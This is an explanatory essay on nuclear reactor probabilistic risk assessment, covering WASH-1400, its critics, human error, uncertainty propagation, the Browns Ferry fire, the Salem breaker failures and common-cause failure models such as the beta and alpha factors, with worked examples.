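Linking also makes later probabilities conditional on an earlier safeguard having worked. If the cooling has worked, the tank valve must have opened, so the sprays fail with probability 0.0025 instead of 0.01. Boyer gives a similar example from spaceflight, in which a spacecraft needs the same controller to detect and isolate a leak of hydrazine, a propellant.

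A reactor has many support systems, such as electric power and control signals, that need the same treatment. Wellock regards the combination of event trees and fault trees as the Reactor Safety Study's key innovation. Software now handles most of this analysis. For the UK version of the EPR, a large pressurised-water reactor, EDF Energy reported using a program that combines the two kinds of tree and automatically accounts for the dependencies within each sequence.

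A program can identify a shared part only if the analysts have given it the same name in every tree, and it cannot find a cause they left out. The cut set for two failed pumps has a probability of 0.03 × 0.03 only if nothing makes the pumps fail together.

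## Failure rates, human error and expert judgement as inputs

The two-pump example used invented failure probabilities, such as 0.03 for a pump. Rasmussen's team needed real ones for the basic events in their fault trees and the initiating events of their event trees. They took some from reactor records and more from other industries, and relied on engineers' judgement where neither source had enough data.

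### Records from reactors and other plants

A failure rate is most reliable when it comes from the same equipment doing the same job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered a few hundred reactor-years too little experience to give meaningful rates for most components, so its team drew mainly on broader industrial records, including those from fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical plants, where pumps and valves work in similar conditions.

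Those records contain little data on equipment surrounded by radiation and hot steam, so specialists estimated the effect of those conditions, and the team raised the failure rates and widened their uncertainties to match. The team also checked whether the parts of selected safety systems met their design specifications, and adjusted the rates for parts that did not. Lewis and colleagues thought that borrowing data from other industries was the best anyone could do, but they found cases where the team had built a probability distribution from a few data points.

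In the study's appendix on failure data, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained that the team could use data with large errors because a risk estimate needs to be accurate only to about a factor of ten. It warned that the same data might be too crude for ordinary reliability work.

One of the main routes to a meltdown at Surry mixes several kinds of input. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, operating experience showed that a plant loses its outside electricity supply about 0.2 times a year. The auxiliary feedwater system, which then removes the decay heat, fails with probability 0.00015, a figure from fault trees. Records also showed a 0.2 chance that the power would still be off about an hour later, too late to restart the normal heat removal. The frequency is:

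0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 per year

The first and last factors come from counts of events, while the middle one comes from a model of one plant. With outside power available, the same system would fail with probability 0.00004, nearly four times lower. Much of the difference came from a backup diesel generator that Surry's two reactors shared and that could supply only one at a time.

The team could compare two of their calculated system failure rates with operating records, and both were right to within about a factor of two. A British reliability group sent similar evidence from some 50 pieces of equipment, for which its predicted failure rates were within a factor of four of the observed ones. These comparisons are good support for the calculations on single systems, but no such check was possible for a whole accident sequence.

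Congress had also asked its General Accounting Office to review reliability predictions for weapons and spacecraft. The office concluded that confidence in a prediction depends on how much the same or similar systems have been tested or used, and that nobody can accurately predict the reliability of major new systems. Rasmussen's team took this as support for its approach, because reactors use parts much like those in other industries. That argument is stronger for pumps in routine service than for pumps running during a meltdown.

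### Operators who cause accidents and stop them

In many of the systems the team studied, human mistakes and maintenance contributed more to failure than broken equipment did. For example, a technician might leave a valve closed after a test. The team looked for cases where one person carried out every step of a task, or where crews tested several components at once, because one mistake could then disable them all.

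Alan Swain, a human-factors specialist at Sandia Laboratories, had developed a way to estimate such errors, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. An analyst divides a task into steps and gives each step a basic error probability based on the kind of action. The analyst then adjusts the probabilities for conditions such as stress, confusing labels or poor training, and combines them in a tree. The calculation must reflect that someone who has made one mistake is more likely to make the next.

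Suppose a technician must reopen two valves after a test and forgets each with probability 0.01 (the numbers here are invented). If the two lapses were independent, the technician would forget both valves with probability 0.0001. But a technician who forgets the first valve may have skipped the whole page of instructions. If that raises the chance of forgetting the second valve to 0.5, the probability of forgetting both is 0.005, 50 times higher. A colleague who checks the work and misses the error one time in ten would lower the probability that both valves stay closed to 0.0005.

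Human error had a large effect on the estimate for Surry. The team put the probability that the switch to recirculation would fail after a pipe break at about 0.006, mostly because of possible mistakes by the operators. Sequences that included this failure added up to about 10 meltdowns per million reactor-years, roughly a quarter of the total for all the main sequences at Surry. If operators were ten times more likely to make these mistakes, that total would roughly triple.

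Lewis and colleagues found the data on human error weak, partly because there had been no strong reason to collect some of it. Event trees also handle time poorly, and an operator may have only a few minutes to take an action that could help. The experts the reviewers consulted thought the team had handled human error well under the circumstances, but nobody had reviewed that work in detail, and none of the reviewers was a specialist in the field.

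Operators can also rescue a plant in ways no analyst has foreseen. In March 1975 a worker's mistake at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that disabled many of the safety systems. The staff improvised, at one point relying on a pump meant for another purpose, until they had repaired the valves they needed. The reviewers concluded that human intervention had saved the reactor. They thought Rasmussen's team had probably given operators too little credit for their ability to improvise, and that the trees might have missed some serious human errors. They saw no easy way to weigh these against each other, so it is unclear whether better modelling of people would have raised or lowered the estimate.

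### Judgement in place of data

Some steps had no usable record, so the team assigned them subjective probabilities, which express a person's degree of belief. Critics argued that this made the results mere opinion, but the reviewers considered subjective probabilities necessary and appropriate. Without them, the team could not have reached any numerical conclusion.

The reviewers gave the example of horse racing, where the final odds are the subjective probabilities of handicappers and bettors, yet match the results very closely over many races. They also pointed out that experienced engineers had judged individual steps of a kind they knew, and that nobody on Rasmussen's team had guessed the probability of a meltdown as a whole.

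The comparison is limited because handicappers learn the result of every race, while engineers rarely learn whether a probability of one in 10,000 was right. The reviewers partly accepted this objection. They saw a risk of really major errors where there was no experience at all, and cited the failure of the reactor's pressure vessel, which the team had put at one in ten million per year.

In that case the team could test how much the guess mattered. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that vessels would have to fail at least 100 times more often than estimated before they contributed noticeably to the frequency of meltdowns at Surry, so a smaller error in the guess would have had little effect on the result. Such a test is impossible when the guess is one of the main factors in a dominant sequence.

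Lewis and colleagues required that analysts label each subjective probability clearly and state the limits within which it is valid. The team had often failed to do this, and the reviewers found it "quite annoying" that a reader could not tell whether a number came from measurement, opinion or a model. They objected more strongly to a few of the models, including a formula for the joint failure of control rods and a calculation of when valves would fail at Browns Ferry. Where there was very little evidence, they preferred upper and lower bounds to a single number.

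### Carrying uncertainty through the trees

Rasmussen's team gave each failure rate a central value and a range. They described the ranges with lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. This shape suits errors that multiply, because it makes an estimate as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. It also rules out negative rates.

An analyst can specify a lognormal distribution with its median and its error factor, which is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. A median of 0.001 with an error factor of 3 means the analyst is 90% confident that the true value is between 0.00033 and 0.003. Most of the study's failure rates had error factors of 3 or 10, and a few had 30.

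The reviewers found that the team had fitted the lognormal curve to nearly everything. Some of the data did not look lognormal, and in some graphs every data point was on the same side of the fitted curve. But the reviewers judged that none of the fits they saw was likely to be wrong by more than a factor of two, or at most three. The team had also found that the exact shape of the distribution made little difference when the ranges were so wide.

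The team combined the ranges using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each failure rate from its distribution, calculates the result of the whole tree, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is.

For a simple chain no simulation is necessary. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity has a standard deviation σ, and two formulas connect it to the error factor (EF) and the mean:

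σ = ln(EF) / 1.645

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Suppose a chain has five steps, each with a median probability of 0.1 and an error factor of 3. For each step, σ is 0.668 and σ² is 0.446. If the errors in the five steps are independent, their variances add, so the product has σ² = 2.23 and σ = 1.49. Its error factor is e^(1.645 × 1.49), or about 11.7, and its mean is e^(2.23/2), or about 3.05, times its median.

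| | Median | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.3 | 0.125 |
| Product of five steps | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 8,600 | 1 in 33,000 |

The errors partly cancel, because an analyst who is too optimistic about one step may be too pessimistic about another. They do not cancel if one optimistic analyst has judged every step, or if all five rates come from the same flawed records. In the worst case, all five are wrong in the same direction by the same factor, and the error factor of the product is 3^5 = 243. The 95th percentile is then about 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 8,600.

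A similar problem arises when two identical parts share one uncertain failure rate. Suppose an accident requires two valves of the same type to fail, and the failure probability for that type has a median of 0.001 and an error factor of 10. Multiplying the medians gives one in a million. A simulation that draws a separate value for each valve gives a mean of about 7 in a million. But any error in the data applies to both valves, so the simulation should draw one value and use it for both. The mean is then about 50 in a million, even though nothing physical connects the two failures.

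### One meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years

The team's headline result was about one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, or 50 per million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave the frequencies of the main sequences at each plant:

| Plant and route to meltdown | Meltdowns per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Surry: pipe break of ½ to 2 inches | 20 |
| Surry: transient, then loss of heat removal | 9 |
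| Surry: pipe break of 2 to 6 inches | 6 |
| Surry: valve failure that sends high-pressure water into low-pressure pipes | 4 |
| Surry: pipe break larger than 6 inches | 3 |
| Surry: rupture of the reactor vessel | 0.1 |
| Peach Bottom: transient, then loss of heat removal | 16 |
| Peach Bottom: transient, then failed shutdown | 12 |

Large pipe breaks, which engineers had worried about most, were a minor contributor to risk because small breaks were ten times as common and the systems that handled them were not much more reliable than those for large breaks. At Peach Bottom, pipe breaks in general contributed very little to risk.

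The routes in the table add up to about 42 for Surry and 28 for Peach Bottom, both below the headline figure. The team gave two reasons why their totals could exceed the sum of the sequences. The first is that the median of a sum of skewed quantities is usually higher than the sum of their medians. The second is a procedure called smoothing, which assigned 10% of the probability of each release category to each of its neighbours, in case the team had misjudged the size of some releases. As a result, one category was listed at six in a million although its own sequences added up to less than one in a million. Lewis and colleagues called smoothing "plain wrong", although it had raised the estimate of risk.

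The team expected most meltdowns to do little harm outside the plant. They estimated that an accident killing ten or more people within about a year would happen once in three million reactor-years, or in about one of every 150 meltdowns.

The Reactor Safety Study gave the probabilities in its graphs of accident consequences an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction. Applying this factor to its meltdown estimate gives a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. This is narrower than the range of the five-step chain, although many of the inputs had error factors of 10, because errors partly cancel when sequences are added up. The total of ten equal sequences, each with an error factor of 10, has an error factor of only about 3 if their errors are independent. If the errors all go the same way, the error factor stays at 10.

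The reviewers were certain that 5 was too small, but they had no time to calculate a better figure. They found that the team had left out some uncertainties, including some about how the containment might fail and about the health effects of radiation. They could not say whether the central estimate was too high or too low. The team's pessimistic assumptions and neglect of operators' ingenuity pushed it up, while failures from shared causes and missing sequences might have made it too low.

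Using two reactors to represent about 100 added further uncertainty. Peach Bottom had an automatic device that stops the pumps circulating water through the core if shutdown fails, which made a meltdown after such a failure ten times less likely. Many other reactors did not have the device in 1975. Without it, the last row of the table would be about 120 instead of 12, and Peach Bottom's total would be nearly five times higher. The team did not widen their range to allow for such differences.

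The Reactor Safety Study multiplied its per-reactor estimate by 100 and put the chance of a meltdown somewhere in the United States at one in 200 per year, even though the existing reactors differed from the two it had examined. In the same summary, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told readers not to multiply by 1,000 for the fleet expected in 2000, because future reactors would differ from those two.

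### The median is not the average

The team gave medians, but some readers took them for means. A lognormal distribution has a long upper tail, so its mean is higher than its median. These readers therefore thought the team had predicted fewer failures than it actually had. Lewis and colleagues blamed poor explanation rather than bad statistics, since either the median or the mean describes the distribution if the reader also knows its spread.

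For decisions the difference matters, because the expected number of accidents in a fleet is the number of reactors multiplied by the mean. If the headline figure is the median of a lognormal distribution, the mean depends on how uncertain the estimate is:

| Error factor | 5th to 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 7,500 |
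| 30 | 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 670 | 1 in 2,400 |

The finding that the team understated its uncertainty is also a reason to expect more meltdowns, even if its median was exactly right. The expected number would be five times higher with an error factor of 30 than with an error factor of 5.

### Panels of experts

The choice of experts can also narrow a range. The physicians and biologists whom Rasmussen's team consulted settled on 510 rads (a unit of absorbed dose) as the dose that would kill half of those exposed within 60 days, given careful medical treatment. The reviewers considered this as reasonable as any other estimate, but found respectable opinions from 400 to 600 rads. Using 400 rads would double the number of early deaths, and using 600 would halve it. With minimal treatment, early deaths would be about three times higher.

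For cancer the disagreement was wider. The team assumed that radiation adds a fixed number of cancers, whatever the natural rate. If radiation instead multiplies the natural rate, deaths could be up to four times higher. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the group was too narrow to cover the full range of scholarly opinion and therefore understated its uncertainty.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made expert judgement more formal in its next major risk study, a 1990 analysis of five plants known as NUREG-1150. Analysts asked panels of specialists many of the study's hardest questions, which were about events that nobody had seen, such as how far the pressure in the containment would rise if a molten core burst out of its vessel. The experts first trained in expressing uncertainty as probabilities. They then studied the evidence, discussed it with one another, and gave their estimates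 separately, so that no one had to agree with the group. The analysts averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights and recorded the reasoning.

Averaging experts' probabilities gives the highest estimate great influence. Suppose five experts put the probability of an event at 0.3, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The average is 0.082, the middle estimate is 0.01, and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 0.008, about a tenth of the simple average. The simple average is well justified if each expert is equally likely to be right, because it is then the overall probability of the event.

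Averaging expert judgements can also give a number that no one on the panel believes. If half the experts think a containment will almost certainly fail and half think it almost certainly won't, the average probability of failure is about 0.5. The full distribution is more informative than the average because its two humps show the disagreement.

James Taylor, the Commission's executive director for operations, sent the commissioners two outside reviews of the study and reported that both review committees recommended publishing the study as soon as possible (Taylor, 1990, *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*). Rasmussen served on one of the committees, whose report separately discussed expert opinion, distributions with two humps, and whether to present means or medians.

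## Common-cause failures

A common-cause failure happens when several supposedly separate components or safeguards fail for one shared reason, such as a fire, a flood, a design error or a mistake that a maintenance crew repeats on each of them. The plant's drawings would show the tank valve that the two pumps shared, so an analyst could include it in both fault trees. The drawings don't show a fire or a badly lubricated part, so the trees treat the pumps as independent.

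Lewis and colleagues illustrated the value of independence with an accident that requires three separate failures, each with a probability of one in 100. If the failures are independent, the accident has a probability of one in a million. Over 10,000 demands on the system, the chance of the accident is about 1%, but each failure occurs about 100 times and each pair occurs together about once. Staff can use these earlier failures to measure the rates and fix the weak parts long before all three are likely to fail together.

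Suppose three safety components each fail once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million demands. If a shared cause also disables all three once in 10,000 demands, the accident is about 100 times more likely. The shared cause would be hard to detect in the failure records, because over 10,000 demands each component would have failed about 101 times instead of 100. Estimates of AI catastrophe that multiply the failure probabilities of several safeguards can be too low for the same reason.

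Rasmussen's team argued that analysts should not list common causes as separate items, because every component's failure probability is partly independent and partly shared. The team therefore looked for shared causes throughout its trees. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that this search was complete, because it covered only trees the team had already selected for other reasons. A sequence the team had discarded as too improbable could become likely if its failures shared a cause.

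### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant were using foam to seal gaps where electrical cables passed through a wall. One held a lit candle near the seal to check for air leaks, and the foam caught fire. The fire spread along the cables, which carried power and control signals to many of the plant's safety systems.

Safety rules required the builders to keep the cables of redundant systems apart, so that a fire in one cable tray could not disable both systems. Lewis and colleagues found that the plant violated these rules. They also considered it a mistake that the staff had not used water on the fire early on.

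After the reactor shut down, decay heat kept boiling away the water around the core, and the staff had to replace it. Most of the available pumps could deliver water only at low pressure, so the staff had to let steam out through relief valves to lower the pressure. Seven of the eleven valves failed early in the fire, and the staff lost control of the last four about five and a half hours after it began. The only remaining water came from a pump that normally serves the control rods. That pump was too small to cool the core for long, but the staff repaired the valves in time.

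The reviewers called the fire the most serious accident at a commercial reactor of this kind in the United States and said it had compromised the safety systems more than any other event. This single fire disabled several systems that the designers had treated as independent.

Rasmussen's team had published a draft of its study seven months earlier without a numerical estimate for such a fire, and added one to the final version. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), the team reported that adding the fire sequence did not significantly change the results. It estimated that the fire had had a one in 300 chance of leading to a meltdown.

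The estimated total depends heavily on that figure. Such a fire happens about once in 300 reactor-years, judging roughly from the experience with large reactors that the reviewers counted. If the chance of a meltdown after the fire is one in 300, the fire adds 1/300 × 1/300, or about 11 meltdowns per million reactor-years, to the study's total of 50. If the chance is one in 30, it adds about 110 and more than triples the total.

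### A 63% chance from one observation

As part of its calculation, the team estimated the chance that the last four relief valves would have failed earlier in the fire than they did. An earlier failure would have been more dangerous because the decay heat was greater then and the water was boiling away faster.

It assumed that the time to failure followed an exponential distribution, which describes parts that fail at random at a constant rate. The only evidence on the rate was the fire itself, so the team took the observed 5.5 hours as the average time to failure. The chance of a failure before 5.5 hours is then:

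1 − e^(−5.5/5.5) = 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63

The method would have given 63% whether the valves had lasted one hour or fifty, so its result does not depend on the evidence.

Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the valves had not failed at random. They used compressed air from a shared tank, which ran out because the staff had used the valves so often to keep the pressure down. The reviewers compared the calculation to predicting the range of a car that has just driven 250 miles on a full tank of fuel. The exponential formula gives the car a 13.5% chance (e^(−2)) of driving 500 miles on the next tank.

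The valves could still have failed earlier if the operators had used them more often. The probability of that depends on how much air the tank held and how the operators behaved, and the team's formula included neither. The reviewers had the same objection to the team's formula for repair times, since any repair takes some minimum time.

The reviewers also doubted that anyone could say how close Browns Ferry had come to a meltdown. A meteorite that lands within 100 yards of someone can reasonably be called a near miss, because its landing point is effectively random. Hundreds of cars a day pass within five feet of a driver on a two-way street, but few of these are near misses, because the other drivers are steering. The reviewers found few random elements in the events at Browns Ferry and declined to judge whether the estimate of one in 300 was right. They thought the Commission should study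 the fire to learn about construction quality, human behaviour and common-cause failure.

### The square root of two guesses

For failures with no obvious mechanism, Rasmussen's team used what it called the square-root bounding model. The analysts estimated the probability of a joint failure twice, once as if the components were independent and once as if they were strongly linked, and took the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the two estimates.

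Lewis and colleagues illustrated the method with three adjacent control rods in a boiling-water reactor such as Peach Bottom. Tests suggested that a single rod fails to enter the core with probability 10^−4. The two bounds and their geometric mean were:

- **Independent:** 10^−4 × 10^−4 × 10^−4 = 10^−12
- **Linked:** 10^−4 × 0.01 = 10^−6, on the assumption that when one rod fails, all three fail 1% of the time
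- **Estimate:** √(10^−12 × 10^−6) = 10^−9

The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurdly low, and nothing suggested that the truth was as likely to be near one bound as the other on a logarithmic scale. Using a normal distribution instead of the lognormal one would have made the estimate the ordinary average of the two bounds, 5 × 10^−7, which is 500 times higher.

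The team had started from a reasonable principle. An analyst who is unsure which model is right can calculate the failure probability under each model M, weight it by the probability Q(M) that the model is correct, and add up the results:

P = Σ P(M) × Q(M)

With only the two models above, this formula gives 10^−9 if the analyst assigns the linked model a probability of one in 1,000. Even a 10% probability would give 10^−7, 100 times higher. Taking the square root therefore amounts to being nearly certain that the rods are independent, although its purpose was to allow for the possibility that they are not.

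The lognormal distribution also has a mean above the upper bound if the two bounds are its 5th and 95th percentiles. Its median is then 10^−9 and its error factor is 1,000, which gives a mean of about 7 × 10^−6. The distribution is so wide that its mean depends almost entirely on values the team had ruled out.

Some evidence on shutdown systems was available by 1978. The Commission's staff pointed out that the shutdown system of an American-designed boiling-water reactor in Germany had turned out not to work during a test. One failure in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience gives a rate of about 0.0015 per reactor-year. If operators test the system monthly, such a fault stays hidden for two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is broken when the plant needs it is:

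0.0015 × 2/52 ≈ 0.00006

Lewis and colleagues noted that this was four to five times higher than the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for the whole shutdown system. With six significant disturbances a year, the study's estimate implies one failed shutdown in about 2,900 reactor-years. Even at that rate, there would have been about a one in five chance of at least one such failure in 659 reactor-years, so the single event suggests that the estimate was too low but doesn't establish it.

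### Two failed shutdowns at Salem

Stronger evidence came in February 1983 from Salem, a pressurised-water plant in New Jersey. To shut down this type of reactor, the control system opens circuit breakers to cut power to the magnets holding up the control rods, which then fall into the core. Salem had two of these breakers in series, so opening either one was enough to drop the rods.

On 25 February, during start-up at low power, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the control system signalled both breakers to open, but neither did. An operator noticed and shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute. Investigators then found that both breakers had also failed to open three days earlier. That time, an operator had pressed the manual switch at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so nobody noticed the failure and the plant restarted with both breakers faulty.

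If each breaker failed independently once in 1,000 demands (an invented figure), both would fail about once in a million demands. At Salem both failed twice in three days. They failed because the small device in each breaker that releases the latch when its electricity supply is cut was worn and poorly lubricated. The plant had not followed the manufacturer's maintenance advice. Because the same staff had maintained both breakers in the same way, the second breaker gave almost no extra protection.

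The manual switch worked because it also activated a second release device in each breaker, which opened the latch by a different mechanism. The automatic signal did not use that device. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later had plants of this design connect the automatic signal to both devices. In 1984 it also required pressurised-water reactors to have equipment, separate and different from the shutdown system, that would start the backup feedwater and stop the turbine if a shutdown failed.

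### Counting shared failures

Engineers needed a method that used records of joint failures instead of a pair of guesses. In the mid-1970s Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, proposed the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failure probability Q into two parts. A fraction β of its failures come from causes that disable every component in the group, and the rest are independent. For a group of m identical components, the probability that all of them fail is:

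P(all fail) = [(1 − β) × Q]^m + β × Q

Fault-tree software treats the second term as an extra basic event, which is enough by itself to fail the group. With β = 0.1, the results are:

| Group | If independent | Calculation with β = 0.1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pumps, Q = 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.027² + 0.003 | 0.0037 |
| Two components, Q = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.009² + 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| Three components, Q = 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.009³ + 0.001 | 0.0010 |
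| Four components, Q = 0.01 | 0.00000001 | 0.009⁴ + 0.001 | 0.0010 |

The two pumps are about four times more likely to fail together than if they were independent. In the cooling system with the shared tank valve, this raises the total failure probability from 0.0100 to about 0.0127. Three components that each have a failure probability of 0.01 are about 1,000 times more likely to fail together than if they were independent. Adding a third or fourth component hardly helps, because the probability that a shared cause disables all of them stays at 0.001 however many there are.

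The shared term also matters more when components are more reliable. Cutting Q by a factor of ten cuts the probability that both components in a pair fail independently by a factor of 100, but cuts the shared term only by a factor of ten.

The beta-factor model overestimates the chance that every component in a large group fails, because it assumes a shared cause disables all of them, when often some keep working. The multiple Greek letter model accounts for partial failures by adding further fractions. In a group of three, β is the chance that a component's failure also affects at least one other, and γ (gamma) is the chance that a failure affecting at least two components affects all three. The probability that a shared cause disables all three is then β × γ × Q. With β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and Q = 0.01, it is 0.0005, half the beta-factor result. A group of four needs another letter, δ (delta).

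The alpha-factor model, which American regulators now use, starts from counts of events. If n_k is the number of events in which exactly k of the m components failed, then:

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

If records of three-pump groups contain 95 events in which one pump failed, three in which two failed and two in which all three failed, then α_1 is 0.95, α_2 is 0.03 and α_3 is 0.02. The α values are easier to estimate than β because plants record failures as events. In a group of two, each shared event disables both components, so β is 2α_2 / (1 + α_2), or about twice α_2 when α_2 is small.

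Measured values of β are usually well below 0.1, a round figure that analysts often use when they have no data. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an α_2 of 0.0107 for electric pumps that fail to start, based on American data from 2006 to 2020. This corresponds to a β of about 0.021, at which the two pumps fail together with probability 0.0015, compared with 0.0037 at β = 0.1. But for pumps that fail only once in 1,000 demands, even this small β makes a joint failure about 22 times more likely than it would be if the pumps failed independently.

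### What the causes reveal

An average alpha factor combines every kind of cause, which is a problem when regulators assess a particular mistake. If inspectors find that poor maintenance has disabled one pump, they need to know how likely it was to disable the other. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission raises the probability of a common-cause failure in such cases, and has found that this increase often accounts for a substantial part of the mistake's estimated risk. Plant owners objected that the average includes causes unrelated to the failure.

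In response, the Commission and Idaho National Laboratory developed a separate alpha factor for each of five groups of causes. For electric pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues report an α_2 of 0.0347 for environmental causes such as debris or heat, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0152 for design faults, compared with 0.0107 overall. A failure with an environmental cause is therefore about three times as likely as the average failure to involve a second pump.

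*Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) criticises this approach on behalf of the nuclear industry. The database allows only one cause per event, but many failures have several. The paper describes a pump that failed from high humidity after maintenance staff left its control cabinet badly sealed and a steam leak later filled the room with moisture. An analyst could reasonably blame the environment or the staff. Two records in the database sometimes give different causes for the same event.

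Splitting the data by cause also leaves few events in each group. About a quarter of the resulting estimates have error factors above 20, and 5% have factors above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues consider estimates with error factors above 20 effectively undetermined.

Wishart and colleagues' most important objection concerns extreme environmental stress, such as debris that blocks a plant's water intakes. For these events α_2 is 0.219, more than ten times the average of 0.0205 across all causes. The standard method includes them in the average, which spreads their effect over every accident, including those in calm conditions. Wishart and colleagues would instead model them as consequences of the initiating event. The water pumps are much more likely to fail if debris causes the accident, and less likely than the average implies if something else does. Their proposal applies the product rule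 properly, with each factor conditional on how the accident began.

Ma and colleagues accept some of this criticism, but for now they prefer estimates that separate the data by type of component instead of by cause. The separation matters because the starting estimates, before analysts add evidence for a specific component, are 40–70% lower for pumps and generators than for all components together, and two to three times higher for strainers, the filters that keep debris out of the water supply.

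### Fewer failures to learn from

Common-cause failures at American plants fell from 32.8 a year in 1997 to 2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017 to 2020, according to Ma and colleagues. Complete failures of every component in a group fell from 5 a year to 0.5. Even the recent counts may include events that did not stop anything from working. Wishart and colleagues note that 53 of the 164 events from 2006 to 2020 were cases of settings drifting outside their permitted range.

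The decline is good for safety but makes the factors harder to estimate. The Commission and Idaho National Laboratory update them every five years from the latest 15 years of data, and they scheduled an update for 2026 using data from 2011 to 2025. Ma and colleagues expect that estimating the factors may eventually require a new method. New types of reactor have little or no operating record.

One alternative is to simulate how shared causes develop. Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, modelled two emergency diesel generators over 40 years in 12-hour steps. They focused on a brass coupling in the oil system that can crack from vibration, especially if a maintenance crew has fitted it badly. The simulation tracked crack growth, inspections and repairs in both generators, and counted how often one or both failed.

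The simulated α_2 for this coupling was about 0.0023, compared with an industry average of 0.0138 for diesel generators. But only one of the 52 generator failures in the database involved the coupling, so including the simulated value lowered the overall α_2 only to 0.0136. The simulation was more useful for showing that the uncertainty came mainly from the chance of a bad repair and much less from the physics of cracking. Simulating one known fault can refine only part of the average, because it leaves out causes that nobody has thought to model.

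If two redundant digital channels run the same software, one error can defeat both, which is a common-cause failure in the usual sense. If one digital controller operates several safety systems, its failure can disable all of them, but analysts can read that dependence from the design and put it in the fault trees. Ma and colleagues recommend modelling this dependence explicitly instead of estimating a factor for it. In 2024 the Commission asked the laboratory to find out whether operating records could support estimates for digital equipment.

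Analysts are also unsure how to treat equipment in neighbouring reactors, such as diesel generators of the same design on one site. Ma and colleagues report that the existing common-cause factors, which come from records of single reactors, probably overstate how often equipment in different reactors fails from a shared cause. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has warned that uncertainties in the models may lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failures and affect its decisions. Idaho National Laboratory plans to search its records by site instead of by reactor to measure shared failures across reactors directly.

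### Defences against shared causes

Extra copies of a component give little protection against a cause of failure they share, so engineers try to make the copies less alike, keep them apart, or prevent the cause from occurring.

The first approach is diversity, which means doing the same job with different equipment. It protects best against design and manufacturing faults, which Ma and colleagues estimate are 40–80% more likely than the average failure to be shared. The second release device at Salem was a small example, and a backup pump that runs on steam instead of electricity is a larger one. Diversity requires more kinds of spare parts and training, and it does not help if both designs are based on the same mistaken assumption about the conditions they will face.

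Physical separation protects against fires, floods and other hazards that affect one place. After Browns Ferry, the Commission adopted fire rules in 1980 that gave plants several ways to protect redundant shutdown equipment, including a barrier that can withstand a fire for three hours. Separation works only if the plant as built matches the design, which was not the case at Browns Ferry.

Staggered testing addresses maintenance errors and hidden faults. If a crew tests two pumps on the same day every month, it can make the same mistake on both, and a shared fault that develops after the tests stays hidden for two weeks on average. If the crew instead tests one pump every two weeks, alternating between them, the next test reveals a shared fault after one week on average. This halves the time both pumps are broken without anyone knowing, as long as the crew checks the second pump whenever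 it finds a fault in the first. Having different people work on each pump reduces the risk further.

Lewis and colleagues put most weight on preventing the events that start common-cause failures. They listed eight: fires, earthquakes, acts of violence, explosions and flying debris, massive electrical failures, human errors, floods and tsunamis, and tornadoes and hurricanes. They argued that these initiators are mostly known and limited in number. If plants defended against each one and analysts estimated an upper bound on the remaining risk, much of the argument about how to model common causes would no longer matter.

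This advice is sound for fires and floods, where engineers can build a barrier and test it. It is weaker for human error, a category broad enough to include both the candle at Browns Ferry and the neglected breakers at Salem. Its value also depends on how severe an event the plant prepares for. Tsunamis were on the list, but in 2011 one disabled the backup power of several reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan.

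## Accidents missing from the trees, and the accident record

A risk total calculated from event trees and fault trees includes only the accidents that analysts have put into them. Completeness is the extent to which a risk model includes the sequences that matter to the total. If an important sequence is missing, the total is too low.

Lewis and colleagues considered it impossible to make a set of trees mathematically complete, and nobody had claimed to have done so. They thought the useful question was whether analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that their omissions were small. They called an omission significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more. The study estimated 50 meltdowns per million reactor-years, so missing sequences would have to add at least another 50 to be significant.

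### Could the team have missed that much?

One worry was that the team had stopped calculating too soon and discarded too many improbable sequences. The team said the discarded sequences contributed little in total. The reviewers had no reason to doubt this, but they had not checked it.

Another worry was accidents that combine faults from several trees without any shared cause. The study had found some of these, and the method could represent them like any other sequence once an analyst had identified them. The remaining question was whether the analysts had thought of them all.

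The group split on that question. Some members thought that missing sequences might add anything from a small increment to a small multiple of the study's total, but not ten times as much. Some evidence supported them. About 90 organisations and individuals had sent in some 1,800 pages of comments on the draft, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that the team then had to add only one accident sequence to its calculations, the large electrical fire. In the three years after the final version, analysts recalculated several sequences but found no new one that doubled or tripled the total.

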